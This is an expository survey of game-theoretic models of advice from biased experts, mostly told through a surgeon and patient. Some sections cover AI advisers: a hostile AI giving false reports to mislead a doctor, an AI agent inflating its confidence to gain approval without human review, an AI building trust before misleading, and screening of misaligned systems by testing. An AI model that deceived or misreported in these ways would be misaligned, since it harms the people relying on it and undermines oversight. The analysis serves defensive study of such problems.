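If the surgeon doesn't disclose his motive, he can usefully tell the patient whether to have "more" or "less" surgery. A surgeon who earns a fee says "more" whenever the state is above 0.25, and one who works for the insurer says it only when the state is above 0.75. The state averages 0.6875 when she hears "more", so she chooses that. When she hears "less", she chooses 0.3125. At his own cut-off, each surgeon's ideal is 0.5, halfway between her two choices, so neither wants to change what he says. Her expected loss is 0.048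 and the surgeon's falls from 0.146 to 0.064, so both are better off than they would be with disclosure.

The surgeon exaggerates to offset the patient's discounting, but when she doesn't know which way he leans, her two possible corrections cancel out. Not knowing matters much less if she lets him decide within limits. If she permits only amounts between b and 1 − b, the upper limit restrains a surgeon who wants too much and the lower limit restrains one who wants too little. Neither surgeon is affected by the limit meant for the other, so she does exactly as well as she would if she knew which way he leaned and set the best cap.

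| Size of the bias | She listens, direction disclosed | She listens, direction secret | He decides between b and 1 − b |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.031 | 0.026 | 0.009 |
| 0.25 | 0.083 | 0.048 | 0.042 |

When investors don't know how biased a stock analyst is, an honest analyst can't fully convey good news. If he thinks very highly of a share, he sounds just like an analyst who is promoting a slightly worse one to please a client, and investors must allow for both possibilities. He can convey bad news more easily, because an analyst who wants investors to buy has little reason to invent it.

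Disclosing an expert's interests is more useful when the expert has several things to compare. In Chakraborty and Harbaugh's model, the listener must know how the expert values them to tell which comparisons he has no reason to falsify.

All these models assume that listeners draw the right conclusions from what they are told, but listeners may not. In an experiment by Cain, Loewenstein and Moore (2005), people estimated the value of the coins in a jar with the help of advisers who had seen it more closely. Advisers who were paid for high estimates exaggerated more when their conflict of interest had been disclosed, and the people they advised did not correct enough for it. For example, a surgeon might add 0.1 to his recommendation when his fee is secret and 0.2 when he has disclosed it. A patient who subtracts 0.05 on learning of the fee then ends up 0.15 above her ideal, compared with 0.1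 when the fee is secret. Cai and Wang's receivers made a similar mistake, although they knew the senders' bias exactly.

Organisers can also choose how much detail to disclose about experts' conflicts of interest. *Anonymous Accountability* (Lukyanov and Salakhov, 2026) analyses a panel whose members publish named opinions and want to be thought competent. Each member leans towards one answer and loses something by reporting evidence against it. If the organisers publish everyone's conflicts by name, the public partly excuses a member who reports what his interests would predict, so he has less reason to follow the evidence. The organisers could instead wait until all the opinions are in and publish only how many members lean each way. If the opinions are the same, the public can learn just as much about the question from this number as from the named list.

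In a large panel where almost everyone reports in line with his interests, the reputational reward for defying them is four times as large under no disclosure as under named disclosure, and five times as large as under named disclosure when only the numbers are published. This result is theoretical, and no organisation seems to have tried it out. All three policies still allow an equilibrium in which nobody defies his interests. The result also assumes that outsiders can't work out each member's conflicts for themselves, which on many panels they could.

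### Choosing what to tell an AI that may be hostile

A principal who can't tell whether an expert is a friend or an enemy may still be able to limit his influence. Fudenberg and Liang (2025), in *Friend or Foe*, study a principal who consults an AI system about which patients to treat. She decides which facts about the patients the AI may use, without knowing whether it is aligned and wants to help her or misaligned and wants to do her as much harm as possible.

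In their example, a doctor knows that 40% of patients need a risky treatment but not which ones. She gains 1 for each patient she treats correctly, loses 1 for each she treats unnecessarily, and gets 0 for each she leaves alone. Her payoff is the average over all patients, so treating everyone would give her 0.4 − 0.6 = −0.2. So without advice, she treats nobody and gets 0.

She then gives the AI one more attribute, such as a heartbeat pattern that 40% of the patients have. She doesn't know how it relates to the need for treatment. The AI does, and it reports what share of patients need treatment in each group, those with the pattern and those without. She treats everyone in a group if the reported share is at least half. She can check the report only against what she already knows, which is the size of each group and that 40% of all patients need treatment.

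In the best case, the patients with the attribute are exactly those who need treatment, and an aligned AI tells her so. She treats them and gets 0.4. In the worst case, the attribute again identifies exactly who needs treatment, but a misaligned AI reports that nobody with it needs treatment and that two thirds of the others do. The report fits her statistics, since two thirds of the 60% without the attribute is 40% of all patients. She treats that 60%, none of whom need treatment, and gets −0.6.

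She can limit the harm by choosing a rarer attribute, one that only 10% of patients have. A misaligned AI can still persuade her to treat those 10% when none of them need it, and she then loses 0.1. But it can't persuade her to treat the other 90%, because it would have to claim that at least half of them, or 45% of all patients, need treatment, and she knows that only 40% do. An aligned AI can gain her at most 0.1, by identifying 10% of patients who all need treatment.

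This protection holds as long as fewer than 20% of patients have the attribute. At 20%, a misaligned AI can claim that exactly half of the other 80% need treatment, and her worst-case payoff drops abruptly from about −0.2 to −0.4, although her best case is still only 0.2. More generally, if the share p of patients who need treatment is between a third and a half, she can expose a group of just under 1 − 2p. When half of all patients need treatment, no group is small enough to be safe. Even if only 1% of patients have the attribute, the AI can persuade her to treat the other 99%.

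**Between trust and distrust.** Fudenberg and Liang use the term efficient frontier for the combinations of worst and best case where she can't improve one without worsening the other. In the example, the frontier consists of two straight lines connecting three points. At the *trust point* she uses the 40% attribute and gets between −0.6 and 0.4. At the *hedge point* she uses an attribute that just under 20% of patients have and gets between −0.2 and 0.2. At the *distrust point* she tells the AI nothing and gets 0.

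Moving from distrust to hedge lowers her worst case by one unit for each unit it adds to her best case. Moving from hedge to trust lowers it by two, because a misaligned AI can then choose which of the two groups she treats. She reaches the points between hedge and trust by choosing randomly between the two policies. Tossing a coin, for example, gives her an average of −0.4 in the worst case and 0.3 in the best. An attribute that 30% of patients have would be a poor compromise, since it gives her the same best case but a worst case of −0.5.

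Her choice depends on α, the weight she puts on the worst case. We can read this weight as the probability that the AI is misaligned. Trust is worth 0.4 − α to her, hedging 0.2 − 0.4α, and distrust 0.

| Weight on the worst case | Trust | Hedge | Distrust |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.12 | 0 |
| 0.4 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0 |
| 0.6 | −0.20 | −0.04 | 0 |

She should trust the AI if α is below 1/3, hedge if it is between 1/3 and 1/2, and tell the AI nothing if it is above 1/2. If fewer than a third of patients need treatment, there is no hedge point, and she switches from trust to distrust at α = 1/2. A principal might instead simply refuse to risk treating more than, say, 10% of patients unnecessarily. She can still choose an attribute that no more than 10% of patients have, or several rarer ones that together single out no more than 10%.

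When she already knows that the need for treatment differs between groups of patients, such as age groups, she can apply a different policy to each. Fudenberg and Liang consider one group in which 65% need treatment and another in which 52% do. Without the AI, she would treat everyone in both. As α rises, she starts hedging at 0.125 in the first group but only at about 0.48 in the second. In the first group, hedging lets the AI's advice affect up to 30% of patients, lowers her best case only from 0.65 to 0.60, and raises her worst case from −0.35 to 0. In the second, hedging lets the advice affect only 4% of patients, and her best case drops from 0.52 to 0.08.

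She can do better if she knows something about how informative an attribute could be. If at most a third of patients need treatment and α is in a middle range, the best attributes can show that a patient certainly needs treatment but never that a patient certainly doesn't. Suppose 30% need treatment and α is 1/2. She should use an attribute that about 16% of patients have and that leaves every patient with at least a 16% chance of needing treatment. Some patients will then benefit even if a misaligned AI steers her to the wrong ones. This policy is worth about 0.027 to her, while trust and distrust would both be worth 0. With such attributes, she can use the AI until α reaches about 0.71. But she has to be sure of the 16% minimum, and it isn't obvious how she could be when she doesn't know what the attribute means.

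The harm stays within these bounds only because the AI can't dispute the statistics she starts with. If it had supplied the 40% figure, checking its report against that figure would not protect her. She must also know how common each attribute is and be able to find an attribute with almost any frequency. In the model, the AI only reports to her and never acts on its own. The best and worst cases both assume an attribute that perfectly matches the need for treatment, so with most real attributes, an aligned AI would help less and a misaligned one would do less harm. For the same reason, α is not quite the probability that the AI is misaligned.

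In Fudenberg and Liang's model, the AI is either completely aligned or completely hostile, and they leave partial alignment to future work. The surgeon with a bias of 0.1 is partially aligned, so their proof that a single two-way split of patients is enough does not extend to him. They also study only one decision. An AI that advised the principal repeatedly could behave like Sobel's enemy and report accurately about small groups until she trusted it with a large one.

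## Checking the expert's work, scoring his reports and imposing penalties

So far, the most the surgeon could lose by misleading the patient was her trust in his later advice. She can rely on him more if he has to prove what he says, if he loses something by lying, or if she sometimes checks his claims.

### Evidence he can withhold but not forge

Suppose the surgeon has a scan that shows exactly how much surgery would be best. He can show it to the patient or say nothing, but he can't alter it. Grossman (1981) and Milgrom (1981) began the study of this kind of evidence. In their approach, the expert ends up revealing everything.

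Let s be the amount of surgery she chooses if he shows her nothing. With b = 0.1, if he shows her the scan, she chooses θ, which is 0.1 below his ideal. Silence is better for him only if s is closer to his ideal, so s must be between θ and θ + 0.2. Every surgeon who stays silent has therefore seen a knee that calls for less than s, and a patient who realises this will choose less than s. The same reasoning applies to any lower amount, until she reaches 0. She then treats silence as a sign of a healthy knee, and he shows her every scan. This *unravelling* cuts her expected loss to zero and his from 0.041, under cheap talk, to 0.01.

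The argument fails if she doesn't know whether he has a scan. Suppose one patient in five has no usable scan, in which case the surgeon knows no more than she does. He may now be silent because he has nothing to show, so she can't treat silence as proof of a healthy knee. In equilibrium she chooses 0.42 when he shows her nothing, and he hides every scan between 0.22 and 0.42. With a bias of 0.2, he hides every scan below 0.31. A hospital could restore the unravelling by scanning every knee and telling patients that a scan exists.

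When evidence is imperfect, a principal may gain by committing in advance to a rule for judging it. Earlier work had found that such commitment gains her nothing when evidence is hard and the expert wants the same thing whatever the state. *The Importance of Commitment Power in Games with Imperfect Evidence* (Silva, 2020) shows that this result depends on the evidence being perfectly accurate.

### When lying is costly but possible

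Most experts can lie, at a price. Kartik (2008), in *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs*, lists three reasons for the price: random audits with penalties, the work of falsifying records, and a plain dislike of lying. He adds such a cost to Crawford and Sobel's model. In the knee example, if the surgeon reports m, his loss becomes

(y − θ − b)² + k(m − θ)²

where k measures how expensive lies are. With k = 0, this is cheap talk again.

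Suppose the patient can work out the state from the expert's report. Making her believe her knee is slightly worse raises his payoff by 2b per unit of belief, while raising his report lowers it by 2k(m − θ) per unit of exaggeration. The two have to balance, so except in the lowest states, he exaggerates by nearly b/k. With b = 0.1 and k = 1, a report of 0.4 means that the knee calls for about 0.30, and the patient knows it. If the expert reported 0.3 instead, he would avoid the loss from lying, but she would choose about 0.2, so he has to exaggerate for her to understand him correctly.

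The scale stops at 1, so he has no room to exaggerate about the worst knees. Here he reports 1 for every knee above about 0.86. Kartik proves that some bunching at the top remains however costly lies are. In this example the patient's expected loss is only about 0.0002. Even with k = 0.25, when he reports 1 for every knee above 0.62, she loses about 0.0045, roughly half of what she loses under the best cap on his discretion. So when lies are costly, listening to him can be better than delegating. But she has to know b/k to interpret his reports.

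### How often to check

Audits are one source of lying costs that a principal can control. Suppose an expert gains g from a lie if nobody finds out. If the principal catches him, he loses the gain and pays a penalty P, which might be a fine, a lost licence or damages for malpractice. If she catches him with probability p, lying gives him (1 − p)g − pP on average. This is negative when

p > g/(g + P)

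If a surgeon would gain $2,000 from an unnecessary operation but would instead pay an $18,000 penalty if caught, more than 10% of lies must be caught to deter lying. If a check always exposes a lie, checking just over 10% of cases is enough.

If a check exposes only a share d of lies, she has to check more than g/[d(g + P)] of them.

| Share of lies that a check exposes | Share of cases she must check |
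|---|---|
| 100% | 10% |
| 50% | 20% |
| 20% | 50% |
| 10% | 100% |
| 5% | no rate is enough |

In the last row, the surgeon profits from lying even if she checks every case. She would have to raise the penalty above $38,000.

The expert also chooses which lies to tell. Suppose a check exposes 90% of forged scans but only 5% of cases in which the surgeon overstates what a borderline scan means. Checking 15% of cases is enough to stop forgery, but he can still overstate. The auditor will find few lies and may conclude that he is honest.

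Checks can also wrongly implicate honest experts. If a check exposes half of all lies but also wrongly implicates one honest surgeon in ten, honesty no longer fully protects a surgeon from penalties, so the share of cases that must be checked to deter lying rises from 20% to about 24%. At that rate, an honest surgeon expects to pay about $440 per case in undeserved penalties, so he will want higher fees or stop taking patients.

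All these rates assume that the principal can commit to checking. If the threat stops the expert from lying, she seems to have no reason to pay for checks. Suppose a check costs her $300, exposes a lie half the time, and saves her $6,000 when it does. Without commitment, she will check only if at least 10% of reports are false. In equilibrium the expert lies 10% of the time and she checks 20% of cases, which leaves him indifferent about lying and her indifferent about checking. A larger penalty would let her check less often, but he would still lie 10% of the time, because that rate depends only on her costs and savings.

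Penalties also require an expert who has something to lose. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024) show in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation* that repeated testing can screen out a misaligned AI system without punishment. Their result depends on strong assumptions, including that the system can't be sure whether a task is real or a test.

### Discretion up to a limit, checks beyond it

A principal can let the expert act freely up to a threshold and check what he knows only when he asks to go further, rather than checking cases at random. Halac and Yared (2020), in *Commitment versus Flexibility with Costly Verification*, prove that this rule, a threshold with an escape clause, is best if the expert is biased towards higher actions and verification is cheap enough. After verification, the expert gets the action that is right for the principal.

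For example, suppose the surgeon always wants 25% more surgery than the patient does, so his bias grows with the severity of the case. An independent examination reveals the severity but adds 0.01 to her loss.

| Rule | Her expected loss, including examinations |
|---|---|
| Every knee is examined | 0.0100 |
| Free choice up to 0.83, nothing beyond | 0.0093 |
| Free choice up to 0.5, examination beyond | 0.0067 |

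Under the last rule, a surgeon who sees a knee at 0.6 would like to do 0.75. Without an examination he can do at most 0.5, so he requests one and does 0.6. If the knee is at 0.45, he would like to do about 0.56 but settles for 0.5, because an examination would limit him to 0.45. The patient therefore pays for an examination only when his bias would have harmed her most. As with a simple cap, she must be bound not to correct his choices below the threshold.

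When verification is more expensive, Halac and Yared find that the principal may do better to verify only intermediate actions and let the expert take lower and higher ones unchecked. This requires that she be able to commit in advance to choosing an inefficient action, even after she has decided whether to verify and seen the result. If she cannot, the threshold with an escape clause is always best.

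In a long relationship, the principal can also give the expert less to do. Ahmadzadeh (2026), in *Trust with Evidence*, studies an expert who must work to learn the state and is biased towards one action. The principal can verify at a cost, reduce his workload or dismiss him. Reducing his workload is always useful, even when verification is cheap.

### Paying to inspect what he proposes

In Kleinberg and Kleinberg's model, the search firm proposes a candidate and the company can see what that candidate is worth. *Delegation with Costly Inspection* (Hajiaghayi, Krysta and colleagues, 2025) drops this assumption. The agent knows the value of every option and may lie about it. The principal knows only how likely the different values are, and she can either pay to inspect an option or accept it without inspection.

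Suppose there are a hundred options, each worth 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing, and each inspection costs 1. If the principal searches alone, she can't do better than picking an option blindly, which is worth 1 on average. Suppose she instead asks the agent to propose an option and accepts it only if an inspection shows that it is worth 100. He has no reason to propose a worthless option, because she would reject it. There is a 63% chance that he has a valuable one to propose, so she expects about 63 after paying for a single inspection.

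But always inspecting the proposal can also be a bad rule. If the only option is worth 10 and costs 12 to inspect, she should take it uninspected. Hajiaghayi and colleagues show that neither searching alone nor inspecting a single proposal guarantees her any fixed share of what the best mechanism would get her. She can guarantee a fixed share by using the better of two rules, which are to take the option with the highest average value without inspecting it, or to inspect the agent's proposal and accept it if its value minus the inspection cost reaches a threshold. If asking the agent is free, this gets her at least a third of the optimum, whatever the agent's preferences.

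The proof bounds the optimum from above. Let M be the highest average value of any single option, and let S be the average value of the best option after subtracting the cost of inspecting it (or zero, if none is worth inspecting). If the agent prefers options with low inspection costs, no mechanism can get the principal more than M + S. The first rule gets her M, and the second gets her at least S/2. If the better of the two gets her V, then M is at most V and S is at most 2V, so the optimum is at most 3V.

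Hajiaghayi and colleagues give an example in which their procedure gets barely more than a third of the optimum. Two options are free to inspect, and each is worth 100 with a probability of 1% and otherwise nothing. A third option is always worth 1 and costs 1 to inspect. The best plan is to inspect the first two and fall back on the third, which gets her about 2.97. Their procedure chooses between the two rules by comparing M, which is 1, with the guaranteed S/2, which is just under 1, so it takes the third option at once. If she instead calculated the second rule's actual expected payoff, she would find that it is 1.99, about twice the guarantee, and choose that rule, which gets two thirds of the optimum.

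If all options cost the same to inspect, some mechanism guarantees the principal half of the optimum. The share that mechanisms can guarantee falls when asking the agent is expensive. For example, it drops to a quarter if asking costs a quarter of S.

### Paying for accurate confidence

When the outcome becomes known later, the principal can also reward the expert for stating the right probability. A scoring rule is *strictly proper* if the expert does best, on average, only by reporting what he believes. Under the Brier score, which is strictly proper, the penalty is the squared difference between the reported probability r and the outcome, which counts as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If the expert believes the probability is p, reporting r instead adds (r − p)² to his expected penalty.

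That holds only if nothing else depends on the report. *The Endogeneity of Miscalibration* (Lovén and Tarkoma, 2026) studies the case where the same report also determines whether the expert may act. Its main application is an AI agent that reports its confidence that an action will succeed and needs permission to carry it out without human review.

Suppose the principal gains 6 if an approved action succeeds, loses 4 if it fails, and gets 0 if she withholds approval, so she wants to approve actions whose chance of success is at least 0.4. Approval is worth 0.09 to the agent, in units of the Brier penalty. If she approves every report of 0.4 or more, an agent that believes the chance is 0.2 will report 0.4, because lying raises its expected penalty by 0.2² = 0.04, which is less than the 0.09 it gains from approval. Every agent that believes the chance is above 0.1 gets approval. If all beliefs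 between 0 and 1 are equally likely, the principal's average payoff is 1.35, compared with 1.8 if she could see the agent's beliefs.

She could soften the conflict by making the probability of approval equal to the report. Except near the top of the scale, every agent would then exaggerate by 0.045, which she could subtract. But under this rule she would often approve bad actions and reject good ones. Lovén and Tarkoma prove that no straight-line rule is optimal for her, and that any other rule that sorts agents well gives some of them a reason to misreport.

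They propose accepting the exaggeration and raising the bar. At a bar of 0.7, an agent with a belief of 0.4 is indifferent between reporting honestly and reporting 0.7, because exaggerating lowers his expected score by 0.3² = 0.09, which is what approval is worth to him. Agents with lower beliefs report honestly and don't get approval. Those between 0.4 and 0.7 report 0.7, and those above 0.7 report honestly. She approves exactly the actions she wants to approve, and her average payoff is 1.8. To set the bar, she needs to know the scoring rule, her own break-even point and the value of approval to the agent, but not how common good actions are.

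She could get the same result without a sudden jump by rejecting every report below 0.55 and raising the probability of approval steadily to 1 at 0.7. If the probability rises more slowly than that, she can't sort agents perfectly, though the loss is tiny when the rise is only slightly too slow.

If approval is worth too much to the agent, the principal cannot sort agents correctly by approving every report above some cutoff. Under the Brier score, the most an agent with a belief of 0.4 can lose by exaggerating is 0.6² = 0.36. If approval is worth 0.72, the principal can still sort agents correctly by approving reports of 1 half the time and rejecting all others, but she then gives up half of the gain. A logarithmic score avoids this problem because its penalty for false certainty has no upper limit.

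The agent no longer reports honestly, which matters if anyone else uses its reports. If all beliefs are equally likely, the agent's belief averages 0.55 when it reports exactly 0.7, so a doctor who took that report at face value would be too confident. Charging the agent 0.09 for each approval would make it honest again, but wouldn't improve the principal's decisions, and an AI agent may have no budget to pay from.

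She must also correctly estimate how much the agent values approval relative to accuracy, which for an AI system depends on its training. If she sets the bar at 0.7 and approval is worth 0.16 to the agent, every agent with a belief above 0.3 will win approval, but if it is worth 0.04, only those with a belief above 0.5 will. The model also scores reports on actions she rejects, although in practice she may never learn whether those actions would have succeeded.

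## Consulting several biased experts

A principal who audits an expert needs someone who can tell whether the expert's report was true. Often only other experts can, and they may be biased too. The patient could ask another surgeon, who also earns a fee for each operation, or a physiotherapist, who loses a customer whenever someone chooses surgery. What she learns depends on the direction of each adviser's bias and on whether each hears the other's advice.

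### Speaking in turn

In *A Model of Expertise* (2001), Krishna and Morgan studied a decision-maker who consults two experts. Both know the state exactly, and the second hears the first's advice before giving his own. She does no better than with the less biased expert alone if both lean in the same direction, but always gains from hearing both if they lean in opposite directions. Even then, as Valsecchi notes, she cannot learn the state exactly in every case.

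Two surgeons who each have a bias of 0.1 illustrate the first result. When the best level of treatment for a patient's knee is 0.3, both surgeons want her to have 0.4. The first recommends 0.4, and the second confirms it. She learns nothing from the second surgeon's agreement, and her expected loss is still at least 0.031.

Now suppose the second adviser is a physiotherapist who wants 0.1 less surgery than she does. The surgeon names an amount, and the physiotherapist either accepts it or objects by naming one at least 0.2 lower, which she then follows. If a knee calls for 0.5, the physiotherapist's ideal is 0.4. When the surgeon says 0.5, the physiotherapist could get 0.3 at best by objecting, which is just as far from his ideal, so he accepts. If the surgeon says 0.6 instead, the physiotherapist can object and get exactly 0.4, which is worse for the surgeon than the 0.5 he would have got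 by telling the truth.

This works for every knee that needs at least 0.2. Below that, the physiotherapist cannot name an amount 0.2 lower, so the surgeon could exaggerate safely. In equilibrium he says only that the knee needs less than 0.2, and she chooses 0.1. Her expected loss is 0.2³/12, or about 0.0007.

Krishna and Morgan found that a round of rebuttal can get experts to reveal the whole truth. In the knee example, the surgeon could either name an amount of 0.5 or more or pass. If he passes, the physiotherapist names an amount, and the surgeon either accepts it or names one at least 0.2 higher. The physiotherapist then has to fear the surgeon's objection, because for milder knees the surgeon can always name a high enough amount. The surgeon gains nothing by passing on a badly worn knee, because the physiotherapist would then name the true amount or a lower one.

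| Advisers, with biases of 0.1 | Her expected loss |
|---|---|
| One surgeon | 0.031 |
| Two surgeons in turn | 0.031 |
| Surgeon, then physiotherapist | 0.0007 |
| Surgeon, physiotherapist, then surgeon again | 0 |

These low figures depend on how the patient would react to an objection. She has to follow the physiotherapist's number exactly, even though a physiotherapist who objects will usually name an amount 0.1 too low. This is possible in equilibrium because nobody ever objects, so she sees nothing that contradicts her belief. A real patient might adjust the number upward, which would give the surgeon less reason to avoid exaggerating.

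### Reporting separately

Two surgeons who lean the same way are much more useful to a patient if she questions them separately. Krishna and Morgan (2001), cited in *Cross-verification and Persuasive Cheap Talk* (Atakan, Ekmekci and Renou, 2021), found an equilibrium in which perfectly informed experts reveal everything they know when they report simultaneously.

The patient can believe the lower of the two reports. If a knee is at 0.3 and one surgeon says so, the other changes nothing if he says 0.4 and gets even less surgery than he wants if he says 0.2. Both may as well be honest, and her expected loss is then zero. This rule fails when the surgeons speak in turn, because the first can exaggerate and count on the second to match him.

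With a surgeon and a physiotherapist, she can't just believe the lower report, because the physiotherapist would report too low a number. A disagreement proves that someone lied, but not who, so she has to respond in a way that wouldn't reward either expert for lying. Suppose the surgeon says 0.50 and the physiotherapist says 0.49. If the surgeon is lying, the true value is 0.49, and she can't choose anything between 0.49 and 0.69, because he would prefer that to 0.49. If the physiotherapist is lying, the true value is 0.50, and she can't choose anything between 0.30 and 0.50 for the same reason. She therefore has to choose at most 0.30 or at least 0.69.

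That is a strange reaction to two experts who almost agree. A sensible patient would choose something close to 0.5, and if the experts expect her to, they can gain from small lies. The theory requires only that some belief would justify her reaction, but to be deterred from lying, the experts have to think she would really hold that belief.

### Asking each expert about the other's subject

The patient has an easier way to use two experts if she has two things to decide. Suppose she must choose how much surgery to have and how much rehabilitation to do afterwards. The surgeon wants too much surgery and the rehabilitation clinic wants too much rehabilitation, but each agrees with her about the other treatment. She can ask the surgeon only about rehabilitation and the clinic only about surgery.

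If x is the amount of surgery, z the amount of rehabilitation, and θ₁ and θ₂ are her ideals, the surgeon's loss is

(x − θ₁ − b)² + (z − θ₂)²

His advice affects only z, and he wants z to equal θ₂, so he tells the truth however large b is. The clinic is honest about surgery for the same reason. Similarly, a minister could ask an engineer how safe a bridge design is even if the engineer's firm profits from a higher budget, provided that he is biased only about the design's cost. The two experts never report on the same question, so she doesn't need to threaten them with a strange response if they disagree.

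In *Multiple Referrals and Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, Battaglini (2002) proved that with several dimensions and more than one sender, full revelation is generically possible even when the conflict of interest is arbitrarily large. Each expert can be biased on every subject. Suppose a private hospital wants 0.1 more surgery and 0.1 more rehabilitation than a patient needs, while an insurer wants 0.1 less surgery and 0.1 more rehabilitation. The hospital has no reason to lie about the difference between the two amounts, because shifting treatment from one to the other doesn't bring it closer to what it wants. The insurer has no reason to lie about their sum. If the hospital says that the patient needs 0.2 more surgery than rehabilitation and the insurer says that she needs 0.8 in total, she can work out that she needs 0.5 of surgery and 0.3 of rehabilitation.

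The working-paper version gives a sufficient condition for quadratic losses and simultaneous reports: the experts' ideal points are linearly independent. In the example, the condition holds if the hospital and the insurer are not biased in the same or opposite directions. Two hospitals that both want more of everything could each be trusted on the difference, but neither could be trusted on the total.

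Vespa and Wilson (2016), in *Communication with Multiple Senders*, tested this kind of advice in the laboratory. In some settings receivers learned everything the senders knew, but they usually got only part of the information, and senders tended to exaggerate. Lai, Lim and Wang (2015), in *An Experimental Analysis of Multidimensional Cheap Talk*, used a simpler game with two senders and two questions, each with two possible answers. Receivers got more information from two senders than from one. How much they got depended on whether a sender shared their interests on one of the questions and on how many messages senders could choose from. So people seem to benefit from consulting more than one expert, though less reliably than is possible in theory.

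### Errors and deals between experts

All these results assume that the experts know the state exactly. Suppose instead that each of the two surgeons is equally likely to read a knee 0.05 too high or 0.05 too low, independently of the other. If both are honest and she believes the lower report, her choice is 0.05 too low in three cases out of four, and a surgeon with a bias of 0.1 has an expected loss of 0.0175. If he always names a very high amount instead, she follows the other surgeon's reading, and his expected loss falls to 0.0125. The other surgeon has the same incentive, so they won't both report honestly. She can't punish them for disagreeing either, since honest surgeons now disagree half the time.

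Valsecchi describes a later paper by Battaglini (2004), which proves that when experts observe the state with independent errors, full revelation is impossible however many experts or dimensions there are. The principal wants to reduce errors by combining what all the experts have seen on every question, but to avoid bias she wants to ask each expert only what he has no reason to lie about. In the rehabilitation example, averaging both experts' honest views on surgery would halve the variance of the error, but she can't trust the surgeon's view on surgery.

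The experts' biases may do little damage when the decision maker has enough experts or enough to ask them about. Ambrus and Lu (2014) found that when experts observe the state imperfectly, there can be equilibria arbitrarily close to full revelation if the range of possible states is large enough. Gerardi and co-authors (2005) found that the decision maker can extract a large panel's information by distorting her decisions only slightly, even if each member is not very accurate, because one member's report hardly ever changes the decision.

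When experts can make mistakes, a decision-maker may learn more by hearing them in turn than all at once. This happens in Austen-Smith's model (1993), where two biased experts see independent signals about a yes-or-no question, and it makes little difference whether they lean the same way. Wolinsky (2002) studied many experts who all share a bias, and found that the decision-maker can learn more by letting them talk to each other in small groups that each send one report. Each group chooses its report for the cases in which that report would decide the outcome, and in those cases its members may do better by being more candid than they otherwise would be.

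**Deals.** Experts who talk to each other can also coordinate their lies. Two surgeons whom she questions separately could agree beforehand to add 0.1 to whatever they see. If she believes the lower report, neither gains by breaking the agreement, so they don't need to trust each other.

The surgeon and the rehabilitation clinic have to exchange favours. With a bias of 0.1 each, both lose 0.01 when they are honest. If the surgeon overstates the need for rehabilitation by 0.05 and the clinic does the same for surgery, both decisions end up 0.05 from each expert's ideal, and each expert's loss falls to 2 × 0.05², or 0.005. The patient's loss rises from zero to 0.005. This deal is harder to sustain, because once the clinic has exaggerated, the surgeon would do better to tell the truth about rehabilitation. To keep the deal going, they would need to meet often or see each other's reports.

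A surgeon and a physiotherapist who disagree only about how much surgery a patient needs can't both gain by agreeing to mislead the patient, since any lie that helps one hurts the other.

### Experts who choose what to learn

Two surgeons may also agree because they have read the same scan. If the scan is wrong, both reports are wrong, and comparing them won't reveal the error. But a shared scan makes lies easier to catch, because honest surgeons who have seen it would never disagree. Whether the patient wants her experts to share a source therefore depends on whether she worries more about mistakes or dishonesty.

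Atakan and colleagues study two experts who want the same thing. Each expert publicly chooses a test, privately observes the result, and sends the decision-maker a report that she can't verify. They found an equilibrium in which the experts do as well as if they could commit to reporting truthfully.

The surgeon described earlier persuaded 60% of patients to have an operation that only 30% needed, by binding himself to a rule. Two surgeons can also persuade 60% without binding themselves to anything. Both choose a test that flags every knee that needs surgery and three in seven of the others, and the patient agrees to the operation only if both report a positive result. If one surgeon reports a negative result as positive, the two reports disagree and the patient refuses, so both report truthfully. As with the single surgeon's rule, the patients gain nothing from the advice.

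Refusal works as a response to disagreement because a surgeon can do no better by lying than by telling the truth, whatever the test showed. The paper's main technical result is that such a response always exists when two experts with identical preferences choose the test that is best for them. It may not exist for other tests. Atakan and colleagues also show that it exists when the second expert's preferences are a mixture of the first's and the decision-maker's.

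The patient can do better in other equilibria. In the knee example, both surgeons might choose a perfect test because they expect her to ignore them if they choose any other. Then 30% of patients have the operation and all of them need it. Being able to compare reports lets the patient trust the results of either test, but it doesn't determine which test the surgeons will choose.

### Competing AI advisers

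A doctor who asks an AI system about treatments might prefer one with no stake in the answer, but each of several companies may offer a system that favours the company's own products. In *Emergent Alignment via Competition*, Collina, Goel and colleagues (2026) asked when a user can do as well with such systems as with a perfectly aligned one.

Suppose there are two drugs, A and B, and each patient needs one of them. The doctor gets a payoff of 1 for prescribing the right drug and 0 for the wrong one. Company A's system also gets 1 when she is right, plus another 3 whenever she prescribes A. Company B's system gets the same bonus for B. Both systems gain more from a sale than from the patient getting the right drug. But because she always prescribes exactly one of the drugs, the average of the two systems' payoffs is her own payoff plus 1.5.

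The *convex hull* of the systems' payoff functions is the set of all their weighted averages. The condition in the paper is that her payoff lies close to this set, apart from a constant. Formally, there must be non-negative weights wᵢ that add up to 1, a constant c and an error ε such that

|Σ wᵢUᵢ(a, y) + c − u(a, y)| ≤ ε

for every action a and every state y, where u is her payoff and Uᵢ that of system i. In the example, the weights are one half each, c is −1.5 and ε is zero.

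Each company commits to how its system will converse, as it does when it releases a model with fixed weights. The doctor observes these commitments and makes the best use of the systems. Suppose the companies are in equilibrium. Either could switch to a system that tells the doctor everything she needs, and she would then make the best decision whichever company had switched. In equilibrium neither company gains by switching, so the average of their payoffs wouldn't rise. That average moves exactly with the doctor's payoff, so hers wouldn't rise either, and she must already be doing as well as she could with a perfectly aligned system. If the average only approximates her payoff, to within ε, the error can enter both before and after the switch, so she loses at most 2ε.

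This argument assumes that one aligned system could tell her the best action. Collina and colleagues drop that assumption and prove the same bound for a user who tests all the systems beforehand and then uses only the best one. Their result still assumes that the companies care about what she does after choosing a competitor.

There may also be a third drug, C, whose maker has no system on the market. If the doctor prescribes A to half of the patients who need C and B to the other half, each system gets 1.5 from such a patient on average. Each would get only 1 if the doctor learned that C was right, so neither has a reason to mention it. Competition protects the doctor where the systems' interests conflict, but not from a bias they share.

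#### Tests of the condition

Collina and colleagues tested how well weighted averages of imperfect systems match a user's values. In one test, GPT-4.1-mini scored 1,000 moral scenarios while playing an ordinary person, and these scores stood in for the user's values. They then had another model rephrase the instructions in 100 ways, producing 100 slightly different judges. The best weighted average had about 52% less squared error than the best single judge. In a similar test with average human ratings of films, the reduction was 71 to 75%, depending on whether the weights had to add up to 1. Unweighted averages did poorly, and for films they were worse than the best single judge.

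Researchers compared nine language models' answers to opinion surveys with people's answers. For each person, they looked for the weighted combination of the models' answers that came closest to the person's own. This combination was consistently closer than the best single model's answers.

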